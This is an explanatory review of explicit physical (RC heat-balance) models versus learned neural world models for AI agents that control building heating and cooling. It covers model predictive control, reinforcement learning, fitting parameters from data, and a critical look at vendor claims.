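# Explicit physical models and learned world models for AI agents that control buildings and other infrastructure

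## What a controller needs to predict

In buildings, data centres, power grids and water networks, automatic controllers read temperatures, flows or voltages from sensors and adjust valves, fans, pumps and switches in response. Engineers have begun to hand some of these decisions to AI agents, which are programs that choose their own actions to reach a goal such as a lower energy bill. To choose well, an agent needs to predict how its surroundings will change after it acts, and the model it uses to do this is called its world model. Engineers can write a world model as physical equations, train one on operating data, or combine the two approaches, and they disagree about which to trust with real equipment.

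Most of the direct evidence comes from heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives* (Dierking, Khabbazi et al., 2026) puts the yearly energy cost of these systems at around $1 trillion and their share of global greenhouse-gas emissions at about 15%.

### The layers of control in a building

A building has several layers of controllers. The lowest layer consists of local loops, each of which holds one quantity, such as a room temperature or an airflow, near a target. The simplest is a thermostat that switches the heating fully on or fully off. The review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) gives its typical temperature swing as at least 1.1 °C. Most HVAC loops stay closer to the target by responding to both the size of the error and how long it has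 lasted. Both kinds of loop work from the present reading and need no forecast.

The supervisory layer provides the targets, called setpoints. In many buildings this layer is just a timetable. One test facility in the review heats its rooms to 21 °C from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and lowers the setpoint to about 15.6 °C overnight.

The equipment also has built-in protections that can overrule commands from the layers above. A heat pump's built-in controller keeps the compressor and fans within their capacity. *PhysQ* (2022), a study of learning agents for buildings, assumes a backup controller that turns the agent's request into the action the equipment takes, under settings the agent doesn't know. *Learning Agent for a Heat-Pump Thermostat With a Set-Back Strategy* (Ruelens, Iacovella and colleagues, 2015) describes heat pumps with an auxiliary electric heater that switches on when the house gets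 too cold and can be four times less efficient than the heat pump itself. An agent that lets the house cool and then reheats it too late will trigger this heater, and can use more energy than a thermostat left at one temperature all day.

In principle, an AI agent can tune an existing local control loop, replace it, work alongside an optimiser that computes the path the loop should follow, or choose the setpoints. Choosing temperature setpoints is the most common arrangement in homes, though the evidence is only five field trials. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) lists these trials of learning agents in residential buildings, including the team's own in an Indiana house. In three of them the agent chose a target temperature or a temperature change, and in the other two it sent on/off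 commands or valve positions. Setpoints are practical because most smart thermostats accept them over the internet, so nobody has to modify the manufacturer's controls or void a warranty.

The Indiana agent planned how much power the heat pump should draw, but it could only send the thermostat a temperature. The thermostat followed its own sensor, which was in a different part of the house from the one the agent read, and often stopped the heating early. So a supervisory agent has to predict how the controllers beneath it will act as well as how the building will respond.

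### The heat balance of one house

Control engineers call the condition of a system at a given moment its state. An action is whatever the controller can change, and a disturbance is something that affects the system but that the controller cannot change. In the Indiana trial, the state was the indoor temperature, the actions were the electric power to the heat pump and to its backup heater, and the disturbances included outdoor temperature and sunshine. A world model predicts the next state from the current state, the actions and the disturbances.

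For a house the smallest useful model is a single heat balance:

C dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + Q

T is the indoor temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature and Q the heat that the heating system delivers, in kilowatts. R is the thermal resistance of the house. At 2 °C/kW, the house loses one kilowatt for every two degrees of difference between indoors and outdoors. C is the heat capacity. At 6.5 kWh/°C, warming the house by one degree takes 6.5 kilowatt-hours on top of the losses. The illustrative house has these values, which are close to those that Mulayim and colleagues fitted to the Indiana house (2.04 and 6.5), and an outdoor temperature of 0 °C. The equation leaves out heat from sunlight, people and appliances.

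At 20 °C indoors this house loses 20/2 = 10 kW. If the heating delivers 12 kW, the surplus of 2 kW warms the house by about 0.3 °C in the first hour. With the heating off, the 10 kW deficit cools it by about 1.5 °C. Dierking and colleagues give the exact hourly step, which holds as long as the weather and the heating stay constant within the hour:

T_next = a·T + (1 − a)·(T_out + R·Q), with a = exp(−1/(R·C))

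Here the time constant, R·C, is 13 hours, so a is about 0.926. An unheated house loses about 63% of its temperature difference from outdoors in one time constant. The illustrative house cools relatively slowly, since Dierking and colleagues use a time constant of 8.96 hours, derived from averages across more than 2,000 American homes. Using each predicted temperature as the starting point for the next prediction gives a rollout, a predicted path over many hours.

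A rollout shows why a local loop isn't enough. The occupants in Indiana wanted 18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20 °C the rest of the day. Suppose the heating in the illustrative house can deliver at most 12 kW. If the controller switches it off at midnight, the temperature falls to about 18.2 °C by 1:10 a.m. The house then needs full power from that point on to get back to 20 °C by 6 a.m. But a controller that only reacts to errors leaves the heating off at 1:10, because the house is still warmer than its night-time target. If it holds 18 °C until 6 a.m. and only then turns the heating up, the house doesn't reach 20 °C until about 11:15 a.m.

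### Heat in the walls

The single equation treats the house as one lump at one temperature. Real walls, floors and furniture store a lot of heat and exchange it slowly with the air, a property engineers call thermal mass. Dierking and colleagues fitted a two-part model to summer data from the Indiana house. The air and the surfaces close to it hold 7.1 kWh per degree, and the deeper material holds 17.5, with a thermal resistance of about 0.5 °C/kW between them. With these values, if the air jumps to a new temperature and stays there, the deep material needs almost nine hours to cover 63% of the gap. Some of the effect of a controller's actions in the evening therefore doesn't appear in the air temperature until the next morning.

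The immediate effect of an action also depends on the wall temperature, which an ordinary thermostat doesn't measure. For example, the illustrative house might have walls separated from the air by the same thermal resistance of 0.5 °C/kW, with the thermostat reading 20 °C and the heating delivering 12 kW. If the walls are also at 20 °C, the air warms at about 0.3 °C an hour, as before. If a cold night has left them at 18 °C, they absorb 4 kW from the air, which turns the 2 kW surplus into a 2 kW deficit, and the air starts to cool at about 0.3 °C an hour even though the thermostat reading and heating output are the same.

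*From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) uses a building with this hidden wall temperature as an example of a partially observable decision problem, in which the controller has to infer part of the state from incomplete readings. Ruelens and colleagues give their agent a record of recent indoor temperatures and heating actions, which carry information about how much heat has gone into the structure. *PhysQ* feeds its agent a sequence of past observations for the same reason. Mulayim and colleagues instead fixed the deep temperature in one of their two controllers at 20.6 °C, the average indoor temperature in their data. They judged this acceptable for a house with forced-air heating, though it rules out the cold-wall case by assumption.

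How much of this a controller must get right depends on what its owner wants from it. Dierking and colleagues simulated a June week of air conditioning in the Indiana house with two simple controllers, one that ignores heat storage and one that uses only a rough time constant. At a constant electricity price, each saved $1.15 on a bill of about $25.60. Under a tariff that charges 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in the small hours and 21.4 cents in the early evening, the controller that ignores storage saved $0.56 and the one with a time constant saved $2.03. A controller with a perfect model and perfect forecasts saved $2.35. Cooling a house early to avoid expensive evening electricity requires estimating how long the house will stay cool. This was one simulated week in which the thermostat followed its setpoints perfectly up to the limits of the equipment, so the dollar amounts aren't a forecast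 for real homes. Still, the result suggests that a crude model can capture most of the savings when the goal is this simple.

### What a wrong action costs

In a house, a bad prediction mostly causes discomfort and wastes money. During the month in which Mulayim and colleagues ran their learning agent, the house averaged 18.3 °C against a preferred average of 19.5 °C, and the occupants filed three complaints. A safety filter, which checks each proposed action against a limit, blocked any setpoint below 17 °C. Data centres have less room for error. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) cites a recommended ceiling of 27 °C for the air entering air-cooled equipment, and one common model of AI chip begins to slow down at around 85 °C. When cooling fails outright, the effects can reach people far from the building. In May 2026 Amazon Web Services shut down an overheating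 data centre in northern Virginia, and the crypto exchange Coinbase lost its core trading services for an extended period, according to Futurism's *In Irony-Soaked Incident, Amazon Data Center Shuts Down Due to High Temperatures*. In July a fault in the external power grid took out part of the cooling at a Google Cloud site in the Netherlands. According to ServerNews' *Зона недоступности*, the halls heated up fast, Google switched off servers to protect them, and the outage lasted almost 15 hours. Neither report attributes the failure to an AI controller, so these cases show only the effects of losing cooling. The Dutch outage also suggests why grids are the hardest of the three to control. Supply and demand on a grid have to balance from moment to moment, and a mistake can cut off every house and data centre connected to it before an operator has time to intervene.

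### Where a model comes from and how a controller uses it

An explicit physical model takes its equations from physics, as the heat balance does, and engineers fit a few parameters such as R and C to the site. A learned model, usually a neural network, gets both its form and its content mainly from data. In a combined model, physical equations fix or guide part of the prediction and data supply the rest, as in a heat balance with a learned correction for sunshine.

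The controller also needs a method for turning predictions into actions, and this choice is separate from where the predictions come from. There are two main families of methods.

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model during operation to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Reinforcement learning (RL) improves a control rule, called a policy, by trying actions and observing a numerical reward, for instance the negative of the sum of energy cost and a discomfort penalty. Model-based RL also learns a predictive model and uses it to choose actions or improve the policy. Model-free RL learns the policy, or an estimate of how good each action is, without learning such a model.

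MPC can plan with either a neural network or a heat balance. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that many researchers class MPC as a variant of model-based RL when it learns its model during operation. Even so, people often use "MPC" to mean physics and "RL" to mean learning from data. The academic split between control engineering and machine learning probably encourages this. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues repeat a complaint that researchers in the two fields write the same problem in radically different notation and tend to pick the approach they were trained in.

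RL agents can also learn from an explicit model, a learned model or a combination of the two. Among the earlier home trials that Mulayim and colleagues list, one in Knoxville, Tennessee, trained its agent on a simulator made of thermal resistances and capacities, which is the heat balance with more terms. A trial in Dübendorf, Switzerland, used a neural network as the simulator, and a later one at the same site used a neural network with physical constraints built in.

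Mulayim and colleagues' experiment is the one most likely to mislead a reader who skips this distinction. Its title contrasts RL with MPC, but both controllers used the same thermal-circuit equations to plan 24 hours ahead. The MPC controller kept the parameters that engineers had fitted beforehand. The RL controller started by imitating the old thermostat's behaviour, then adjusted its parameters and the weights it put on comfort and energy every day. Because both relied on physical equations, a difference in their performance isn't evidence for or against using such equations.

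The term "model-free" also needs care, because it describes the learning algorithm, and a project that uses such an algorithm may still depend heavily on a model someone built. Ruelens and colleagues present not needing a description of the building as their model-free agent's main advantage, but they tested it on simulated houses, each with its own heat-balance equations. Mulayim and colleagues point out that most proposed RL methods for buildings must first be trained in a detailed simulator, and that building one for every site brings back the engineering work that RL was supposed to remove. Any error in the simulator then carries over into the policy, which has no explicit R or C for an engineer to correct.

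## The case for explicit physical models

When a house is colder at 7 a.m. than its controller predicted, an engineer with an explicit physical model can look up the thermal resistance (R) and heat capacity (C) used in the prediction and correct whichever is wrong. Control engineers value this, and they usually combine such models with model predictive control (MPC).

### The planning cycle

In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) ran MPC on a simulated house in Brussels with underfloor heating and a 15 kW heat pump. The house comes from BOPTEST, a collection of detailed building simulations, called emulators, for comparing controllers. Every 15 minutes the controller estimates the state of the house, takes in forecasts, plans the next 24 hours and carries out the first step of the plan.

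Estimating the state is necessary because the model has five temperatures and the thermostat measures only one. The five are the room, the solid material inside the house, the walls, the floor and the heat pump's condenser, which passes heat to the heating water. The controller can also read how much heat the condenser delivers while the heat pump runs. It estimates the rest with a Kalman filter, a standard method for working out hidden quantities from noisy readings. The filter uses the model to predict the next reading, compares this with the actual reading, and corrects each estimate in proportion to the gap:

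corrected estimate = predicted estimate + K × (actual reading − predicted reading)

Each estimated temperature has its own K, which is larger when the model's predictions are uncertain and the sensor is accurate. In the earlier example of the house with cold walls, a filter that assumed the walls were at 20 °C would predict an air temperature of about 20.3 °C after an hour, but the thermostat would read about 19.7 °C. Walls 2 °C colder than assumed would explain the gap, but so might an open window or a faulty sensor. The filter therefore lowers its estimate of the wall temperature by less than 2 °C, and later readings lower it further if the walls are cold.

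Liebeskind and colleagues gave their controller perfect forecasts of outdoor temperature, sunshine, heat from people and appliances, and the hours when the occupants want tighter temperature limits. A controller in a real house would not have perfect forecasts.

An optimiser then chooses 96 heat-pump settings, one for each 15 minutes of the next day, to minimise the sum of electricity use and a penalty for predicted discomfort. The penalty is needed because sometimes no plan can keep the house within its limits, for instance when it starts the day too cold.

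The heat balance is linear, meaning that doubling the heat doubles its effect on temperature, so standard software can find the best plan directly, without simulating every possible one. *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control* (Raisch, Germann and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.06 seconds per planning step with this kind of linear model and almost a second with a neural network. Equipment that can only be on or off makes the search harder. The heat pump's fan and water pump in the Brussels house work this way, and planning there took about four seconds of the 15 minutes available.

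Finally, the controller applies the first of the 96 settings, discards the other 95 and plans again 15 minutes later. Replanning corrects small errors, because if a room is warmer than predicted, the new plan uses less heat. The forecasts also let the controller prepare for changes. The emulator's standard controller, which only reacts to the present temperature, accumulated half of its total discomfort in the two hours after the limits changed.

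### Preheating the house

Suppose the illustrative house is at 18 °C during the night and must reach 20 °C by 07:00. It is 0 °C outside and the heating can deliver at most 12 kW. An engineer would give this problem to the optimiser almost exactly as stated:

minimise the total cost of heat, subject to

T_next = T + (Q − (T − T_out)/R)/C for every hour

0 ≤ Q ≤ 12 kW

T ≥ 18 °C during the night and T ≥ 20 °C at 07:00

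The first condition is the heat balance, calculated in hourly steps that assume the house loses heat at a constant rate within each hour. *House Thermal Model Estimation* (Shankar, Gaikwad and Dubey, 2025) uses the same kind of step to fit its models. In the first hour at full power, the house loses 18/2 = 9 kW, and the remaining 3 kW warm it by 3/6.5 = 0.46 °C. The house loses more heat as it warms, so its temperature rises less in each further hour.

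| Hours at 12 kW | Temperature if R = 2.0 | Temperature if R = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.00 °C | 18.00 °C |
| 1 | 18.46 °C | 18.31 °C |
| 2 | 18.89 °C | 18.59 °C |
| 3 | 19.28 °C | 18.85 °C |
| 4 | 19.64 °C | 19.08 °C |
| 5 | 19.98 °C | 19.30 °C |
| 6 | 20.29 °C | 19.49 °C |

With R = 2, five hours of heating at full power leave the house just short of 20 °C, so the heating must start six hours ahead, at 01:00. The exact hourly formula gives 19.92 °C after five hours and 20.22 °C after six, which leads to the same start time. If the optimiser can choose any power up to 12 kW, its plan will cost slightly less than six hours at full power. At a constant energy price, the cheapest plan heats as late as possible, because heat that arrives early has more time to leak out. The first hour then needs only 9.2 kW, just above the 9 kW that holds the house at 18 °C, and the other five need the full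 12 kW.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the engineer has set R to 2 but the house leaks more heat and its true R is 1.8. The same six hours of full heat now bring the house to only 19.5 °C. Replanning doesn't help much, because when the thermostat reads 18.3 °C at 02:00 and the model predicted almost 18.5 °C, the heating is already at full power. To reach the target temperature by 07:00, the heating would have had to start at 21:00 the evening before.

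So a 10% error in R moves the correct start time by four hours. The effect is this large because the heater has little power to spare. At 12 kW, it could never warm the house above 24 °C with an R of 2, or above 21.6 °C with an R of 1.8. With a 15 kW heater, three hours of heating would be enough at either value.

The controller in Shieh and Fu (2026), *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings*, keeps some heating capacity in reserve to avoid starting too late. It starts heating when a slightly later start would miss the target if only 75% of the modelled capacity were available. The reserve has to suit the building. In the illustrative house, 75% of capacity is 9 kW, which cannot warm the house above 18 °C, so the rule would keep the heating at full power all night.

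### Where R and C come from

Engineers use the term resistance-capacitance (RC) network for models like the heat balance, because the equations are the same as those of an electrical circuit, with temperature in place of voltage and heat flow in place of current.

The version with one temperature that Raisch and colleagues use has three parameters: R, C and an effective area A, which sets how much sunshine warms the house. *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control* (2026) uses the same kind of one-temperature model inside an MPC controller. To add a second temperature, T_e, for the walls and roof, Raisch and colleagues write one heat balance for the indoor air and another for this outer shell:

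C_i dT_in/dt = (T_e − T_in)/R_ie + A·Q_solar + Q_heat

C_e dT_e/dt = (T_in − T_e)/R_ie + (T_out − T_e)/R_ea

The model now has five parameters: two capacities, two resistances and the solar area. Shankar and colleagues' largest model has four temperatures (air, walls, attic and the solid material indoors) and 12 parameters. Each extra temperature lets the model include another part of the building that warms at its own pace, such as a heavy floor. But all the parameters must still be estimated from much the same data, usually the readings of one indoor thermometer.

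An engineer fits a network by first guessing a value for each parameter. A computer then simulates a recorded period using its weather and heating data, compares the simulated indoor temperature with the measured one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the sum of the squared errors. The search can settle on values that no small adjustment improves, even though quite different values would fit better, so the result depends a lot on the initial guess. Raisch and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a careful analysis of the building, used to narrow the range of starting values, cut the prediction error from 1.72 to 0.86 °C. The cost of the resulting control differed by 20%.

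Shankar and colleagues compare three ways of fitting a model's parameters. Ordinary least squares treats wrong parameters as the only source of error. Batch estimation also allows for sensor noise and for physics missing from the model. Maximum likelihood runs a Kalman filter inside the fit and scores each set of parameters by how well it predicts the next reading. They used 21 days of data for each fit and found that longer periods barely improved the predictions while making the computation slower and less reliable. Liebeskind and colleagues needed only two weeks of data from ordinary operation and about 16 seconds of computing to fit their five-temperature network. Its typical error was 0.14 °C on those two weeks and 0.25 °C on the next two.

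These short fitting periods are encouraging, but both teams took their data from simulations. Shankar and colleagues' simulated house was their own four-temperature network, so the system they were trying to match was already an RC network. A real house, where people open windows and light the stove, won't fit as neatly.

### Whole-building simulators

Physics-based building models can be far more detailed than an RC network. EnergyPlus, the US Department of Energy's open-source simulator, calculates the energy use of a whole building. NLR, the national laboratory that maintains EnergyPlus, lists designers and researchers among its users in *Building Energy Modeling*. The *Engineering Reference* for EnergyPlus separately covers heat transfer from each surface to the air, wind-driven air leakage, and the bending of window panes under pressure. An RC network combines most of these effects into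 one or two resistances.

Modelica is a programming language for the same sort of detailed work. Engineers assemble a system from ready-made components, such as pumps, valves and heat exchangers, each with its own equations. *Automating Modelica Module Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes the Modelica Buildings library, which supplies these components for heating and cooling systems.

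To use a detailed simulator, someone has to enter the building's geometry, materials, equipment and schedules, and each simulation takes much longer than running a few lines of arithmetic. The equations are also not generally linear, so an optimiser can't solve for the best plan directly. Engineers therefore tend to use these simulators to design buildings and test controllers, and RC networks to plan inside the controller.

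Researchers call the detailed simulators white-box models, RC networks grey-box models and purely data-driven models black-box models. The survey *Machine Learning for Smart and Energy-Efficient Buildings* (2022) reports that white-box models are common in simulation studies, but that experiments in real buildings more often use grey-box or black-box models. An RC network uses data only to set the values of its few parameters, so it is less like machine learning than the word "grey" may suggest.

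### Why control engineers trust these models

An RC network has few parameters, so a few weeks of data can be enough to fit it. Raisch and colleagues compared RC networks with a small neural network on three real buildings, a library in Canada and two houses in Germany. The RC networks predicted indoor temperature better with 12 or 24 days of data, but the neural network did better with 48. In eight simulated buildings, the neural network was already much more accurate with 12 days of data, with an average error of 0.32 °C against 0.92 °C for the best RC method. Raisch and colleagues think the results differed between real and simulated buildings because real measurements contain noise and disturbances. Physical models may therefore have an advantage only while data is scarce, at least for predicting temperatures.

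A model that predicts well can still be poor for control. Engineers point out that the equations in a physical model guarantee that adding heat raises the predicted temperature. In the heat balance, an extra kilowatt-hour of heat raises the temperature of the illustrative house by 1/6.5 = 0.15 °C. If C is wrong, the size of this effect is wrong, but its direction is still right. A neural network doesn't guarantee the right direction unless someone builds that in. This matters more when an optimiser uses the model, because it searches for the actions with the best predicted results and may choose one only because the prediction is wrong.

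When Raisch and colleagues used their models for MPC in the eight simulated buildings, the ranking reversed. They scored each controller on discomfort, energy use and abrupt changes in heating, with lower scores being better. The best RC method averaged 177, an ordinary reactive controller 265 and the neural network 5,503. They conclude that the network predicted badly in conditions unlike its training data. That seems likely, but the network also needed a different and less reliable search method, which may explain part of its poor score. Raisch and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison by Stoffel and colleagues, in which MPC in a simulated office saved slightly more energy with a neural network (8.4%) than with an RC network (7.2%).

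Engineers also want to see the reasons for a decision. If the owner of the illustrative house asks why the heating came on at 01:00, the table above shows the reason. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe poor interpretability as a major problem for learned world models, whose internal variables often correspond to nothing physical. Without that correspondence, reachability analysis, which calculates every condition a system could get into, cannot give physical guarantees. Readable parameters are also easy to change. If the owner replaces the 12 kW heater with a 15 kW one, the engineer changes one number and the start time moves from 01:00 to 04:00, with no data from the new heater. A model trained only on the old heater has no examples of heating at 15 kW in its training data.

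The limits are just as explicit, because the engineer writes "at least 20 °C at 07:00" and "at most 12 kW" into the problem as conditions that every plan must meet. Climate Change AI's *Learning to Control Buildings Like an Engineer* (2021), an article on a method that mixes physics and learning, acknowledges that carefully designed MPC can perform outstandingly "with safety guarantees". But the guarantee applies to the temperatures in the plan. Liebeskind and colleagues point out that the real building stays within its limits only as far as the model and the forecasts are accurate. In the preheating example, the plan predicted 20.3 °C, but the leakier house reached only 19.5 °C.

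### What PassiveLogic and NanoTech claim

Two companies have made physics the selling point of their world models. PassiveLogic, in Salt Lake City, sells controllers and modeling software for buildings. It argues in *Autonomous Buildings* that autonomous control requires physics-based models of the equipment and a computer fast enough to simulate them. In July 2026 it launched what it calls Level 3 autonomy. PassiveLogic (2026) describes this as a "white box" with deterministic, traceable decisions, and says its world model describes "how actions causally produce outcomes".

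These are the control engineers' arguments in commercial language, but PassiveLogic doesn't rely on physics alone. It also calls the system "trainable" and planned to add learning inside the building later in 2026. PassiveLogic's *Hive* says the on-site controller keeps updating the world model during operation.

The July announcement includes no measured savings, prediction errors, or comparison with another controller. Troy Harvey, then PassiveLogic's chief executive, claimed that better control alone could make buildings 30% more energy efficient, according to IoT M2M Council's *PassiveLogic digital twins enable autonomous buildings*. No one outside the company appears to have published a field test supporting the figure.

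NanoTech, a Houston company that makes thermal coatings, launched its product Roovie in October 2026. NanoTech says that most world models are learned approximations of physics, whereas "Roovie's is the physics itself". Roovie calculates the heat balance of every wall, window and system for each hour of the year. AI agents use it to test changes to the building, its equipment and its controls, and a person approves any change to the model. Roovie seems to be more a tool for design and investment decisions than a controller that adjusts valves every few minutes.

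"The physics itself" is an overstatement, because a heat balance can be correct physics and still predict the wrong temperature, as it did when R was 2 instead of 1.8. NanoTech Materials' earlier *AI-Powered Energy Insights* more modestly describes a physics engine that calculates heat transfer and machine learning that predicts "thermal behavior". The same page offers building owners a free report on how much the company's coatings could save them, so NanoTech has a commercial interest in what its model predicts.

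The first of NanoTech's two forms of evidence is that it has validated its software to ASHRAE Standard 140, a recognised method from the American society of heating and cooling engineers for testing building simulation software. The 2023 edition added ranges within which a program's results should fall (ASHRAE, 2025). Passing shows that the program does its calculations acceptably, but not that anyone has entered the right insulation or air leakage values for a particular building.

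The other is calibration, in which NanoTech adjusts each model of an existing building to match 12 months of utility bills. A bill usually gives one total for the month, which depends mostly on how fast the building loses heat. The illustrative house needs 10 kW × 720 hours = 7,200 kWh to stay at 20 °C for 30 days when it is 0 °C outside, whatever its heat capacity. *Data-driven estimation of design heating loads for HVAC equipment sizing* (2026) describes an older method, PRISM, which similarly uses fuel bills to relate fuel use to how cold the weather was. Bills can therefore help to find R, but they contain very little information about C, and a controller needs both to decide when to start preheating. NanoTech says it also compares each model with data from the building's control system every day, which could provide the missing information, but the company has published no results. Climate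 Control News' *AI-driven building models* (2026) repeats the launch claims almost word for word and adds no test. Like PassiveLogic's system, NanoTech's seems to have had no independent field trial.

### The labour of modelling each building

The main objection to explicit physical models is the work they take. Every building is different, so an expert has traditionally had to make a new model for each one, which Climate Change AI calls tedious. An owner who could save a few hundred dollars a year on heating won't pay an engineer for a week's work. Dierking and colleagues report that practitioners and vendors repeatedly name the effort of setting up and integrating advanced controllers as a main obstacle to wider use.

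One reply is that many buildings don't need a detailed model. The better of Dierking and colleagues' two simple controllers uses a rough time constant and a rough limit on how fast the indoor temperature can change. They tried 2,500 combinations of the two numbers in their simulated week of summer cooling. The savings hardly depended on the time constant and depended more on the rate limit, but no combination cost more than a constant thermostat setting. This is consistent with the preheating example, because there is plenty of room for error when avoiding expensive evening electricity but almost none when warming a house by a deadline with barely enough power.

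When a building does need a fitted model, software can do more of the fitting. Raisch and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the resistances, capacities and solar area of an RC network from a day of measurements of indoor and outdoor temperature, heating and sunshine. The RC equations then simulate the same day, and the neural network is adjusted to reduce the error in the simulated temperature. They first trained it on 32 simulated houses, so fitting a new building starts from what it learned there and doesn't require an initial guess from an engineer.

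Fitting the model to a new building took about 12 minutes. The usual method, a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combines and alters its best guesses, took over five hours for each of eight parallel runs. With 12 days of data from the three real buildings, the new method's average prediction error was 0.47 °C, against 0.62 °C for the genetic algorithm. In simulated control, its costs were 13% lower. A practical problem is that the method requires measurements of the heat supplied to the building. Raisch and colleagues say that few buildings measure this directly, so some of the labour may move from fitting the model to installing meters.

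Another reply is that software can generate the model from the building's plans, and the strongest claims for this come from PassiveLogic and NanoTech. PassiveLogic (2025) says in a product sheet that its software creates a physics-based model while the user draws the building. Buildings, a trade magazine, reports that the company is also working with equipment manufacturers on a library of ready-made models of their products. NanoTech says that AI agents working from existing plans, or from just an address, cut the setup from weeks to minutes. Neither company has published figures that would let an outsider check how accurate these models are.

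Shieh and Fu provide a more open test of the idea. They built a controller for a 2026 competition in which a single program must run office buildings that are new to it. The program uses the floor plan to find each room's size and how much of the room borders the outside. A large room warms less for each kilowatt of heat, and a room with a lot of outside wall loses heat faster. These rules give every room a starting model before the program has any data from the building. Every five minutes, the program compares its prediction with the measured temperature and adjusts the model slightly.

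The controller was tested without the floor plan, without the adjustments made from measurements, and without both. With neither, it scored 20 to 42% worse on three sets of simulated buildings, while the losses from removing each one separately add up to only 5 to 10%. So either a floor plan or a few days of data can make up for most of what is lost without the other. The plan helped most in the first days, and the measurements helped most in the weeks that followed.

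The floor plan was less useful when Shieh and Fu moved to a different simulator, a BOPTEST emulator of one office floor. There, the version that relied on the floor plan alone was the least stable of those they tried. The constants that turn room sizes into heat-balance parameters came from the competition's simulator and didn't suit the new one. With the adjustments switched on, starting from the floor plan or from generic values made little difference. Shieh and Fu haven't yet tried the method in a real building, but the result suggests that a floor plan can give a controller its starting values, which will still need to be corrected with measurements from the site.

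## The case for learned models

Supporters of learned models also point to the labour of modelling each building. They argue that if engineers have to correct the equations with measurements from the site anyway, a neural network may as well learn the whole model from those measurements.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, draw on experience at Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the equipment company Trane to make the economic argument for learned models. They accept that a simulator such as EnergyPlus can represent a large building, but think the effort of creating a model is hard to justify for an older building that has none, unless the owner is also replacing major equipment. Someone must then keep the model up to date as the equipment and sensors change. A chiller, the machine that makes cold water for air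 conditioning, loses efficiency over months or years as scale and dirt build up inside it, and recovers at once when a technician cleans it. Temperature sensors also drift, and their readings jump when they are recalibrated.

Operating data contain the effects of all this, and of the people in the building. In *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that occupants change how much heat and ventilation a room needs, and that the number of occupants varies through the day. A heat balance can include the heat from ten people in a meeting room, but it can't predict when they will arrive.

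Refitting R and C, as Shieh and Fu's controller does every five minutes, can take care of some of this, but it doesn't help with an effect that has no term in the equations. For example, neither R nor C describes how the Indiana thermostat tends to stop the heating early, but a model trained on the thermostat's setpoints and the temperatures that followed could learn this behavior.

### Training a model on operating records

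A learned world model takes in a stretch of past readings and actions, together with the actions to come, and produces the readings it expects next. To train it, a computer repeatedly picks a moment in the records, lets the model predict the following steps, and adjusts the network to shrink the error. Yang and colleagues minimise the error over several steps at once:

loss = ‖o₁ − ô₁‖² + ‖o₂ − ô₂‖² + … + ‖o_H − ô_H‖²

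Here o₁ is the set of actual readings one step ahead, ô₁ is the model's prediction of them, and H is the number of steps. The bars mean that each term adds up the squared errors of all the readings, such as room temperatures and occupant numbers.

The later terms matter because small errors accumulate in a rollout. Suppose a model has learned that the illustrative house, unheated, keeps 93.6% of its temperature difference from outdoors each hour, when the true figure is 92.6%. Starting from 20 °C, the prediction is 0.2 °C too warm after one hour and 1.1 °C too warm after 12 hours (9.0 °C instead of 7.9 °C). The squared error at 12 hours is about 30 times the squared error at one hour, so training on longer predictions penalizes the mistaken rate much more heavily.

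The model needs the history because the current readings leave out things like the temperature of the walls. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes a common design with four parts. An encoder compresses the readings into a short list of numbers, and a recurrent state carries information forward from earlier steps. A dynamics network predicts the next compressed list, and a decoder turns it back into readings. In the house with cold walls, the recurrent state would have to hold a substitute for the wall temperature. Nobody has to specify the walls in the model, because the network learns to use the recent heating record when that reduces its prediction errors.

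### Planning, practice and value estimates

An agent can use a learned world model to plan, as MPC does with a heat balance, or to generate training data. RL usually needs a great deal of experience, and a building produces it slowly. The plants that Luo and colleagues controlled recorded one step every five minutes, or about 300 a day. A neural network can predict that many steps very quickly, and the agent can try bad actions in the model without making occupants uncomfortable. Dreamer, a widely used family of RL agents, improves its policy mostly on rollouts generated by its world model.

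A third use is to improve value estimates. Many RL agents learn a Q-value for each action, an estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking it. The usual update adds the reward from one real step to the agent's existing estimate of the reward after that step. In a building that heats and cools slowly, the temperature has hardly changed five minutes after an action, so the update depends almost entirely on the existing estimate. A world model can predict the rewards for the next few steps, so that the estimate covers only what comes later. An agent called TD-MPC combines this with planning by searching over a short series of actions and adding a learned value for the time after the plan ends.

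Another advantage, which Oh stresses, is that a model of how the surroundings behave doesn't depend on the task. If the electricity company changes its tariff, an agent with a world model can keep the model and plan with the new prices. A policy trained under the old tariff has the old prices built into its behaviour and needs more training.

### A world model that holds the action constant

Yang and colleagues use their model more narrowly than Dreamer or TD-MPC does. Their main test is a simulated seven-zone office in Hebei, China. Every five minutes, the controller chooses one of four settings for the fan unit in each zone. This gives 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations at each step and about 4.4 trillion possible sequences over 15 minutes.

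A planner doesn't have to try every sequence, but Yang and colleagues expect long searches to take a lot of computation with so many fans. They also worry about the accumulating errors described above. They argue that the main difficulty in a slow thermal system is predicting where the temperature is heading under the current settings.

So their world model predicts only what will happen if the current action continues. In the training data, the fan settings stay constant over the predicted steps but can vary freely in the history before them. A neural network designed for long sequences predicts the temperatures and occupancy from this history. In the illustrative house at 20 °C, with the heating held at 12 kW, the equivalent prediction would be 20.3, 20.6 and 20.8 °C over the next three hours.

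A second network, the Q-network, takes this prediction as an input and scores each alternative against carrying on as before:

advantage of an action = Q(action) − Q(current action held)

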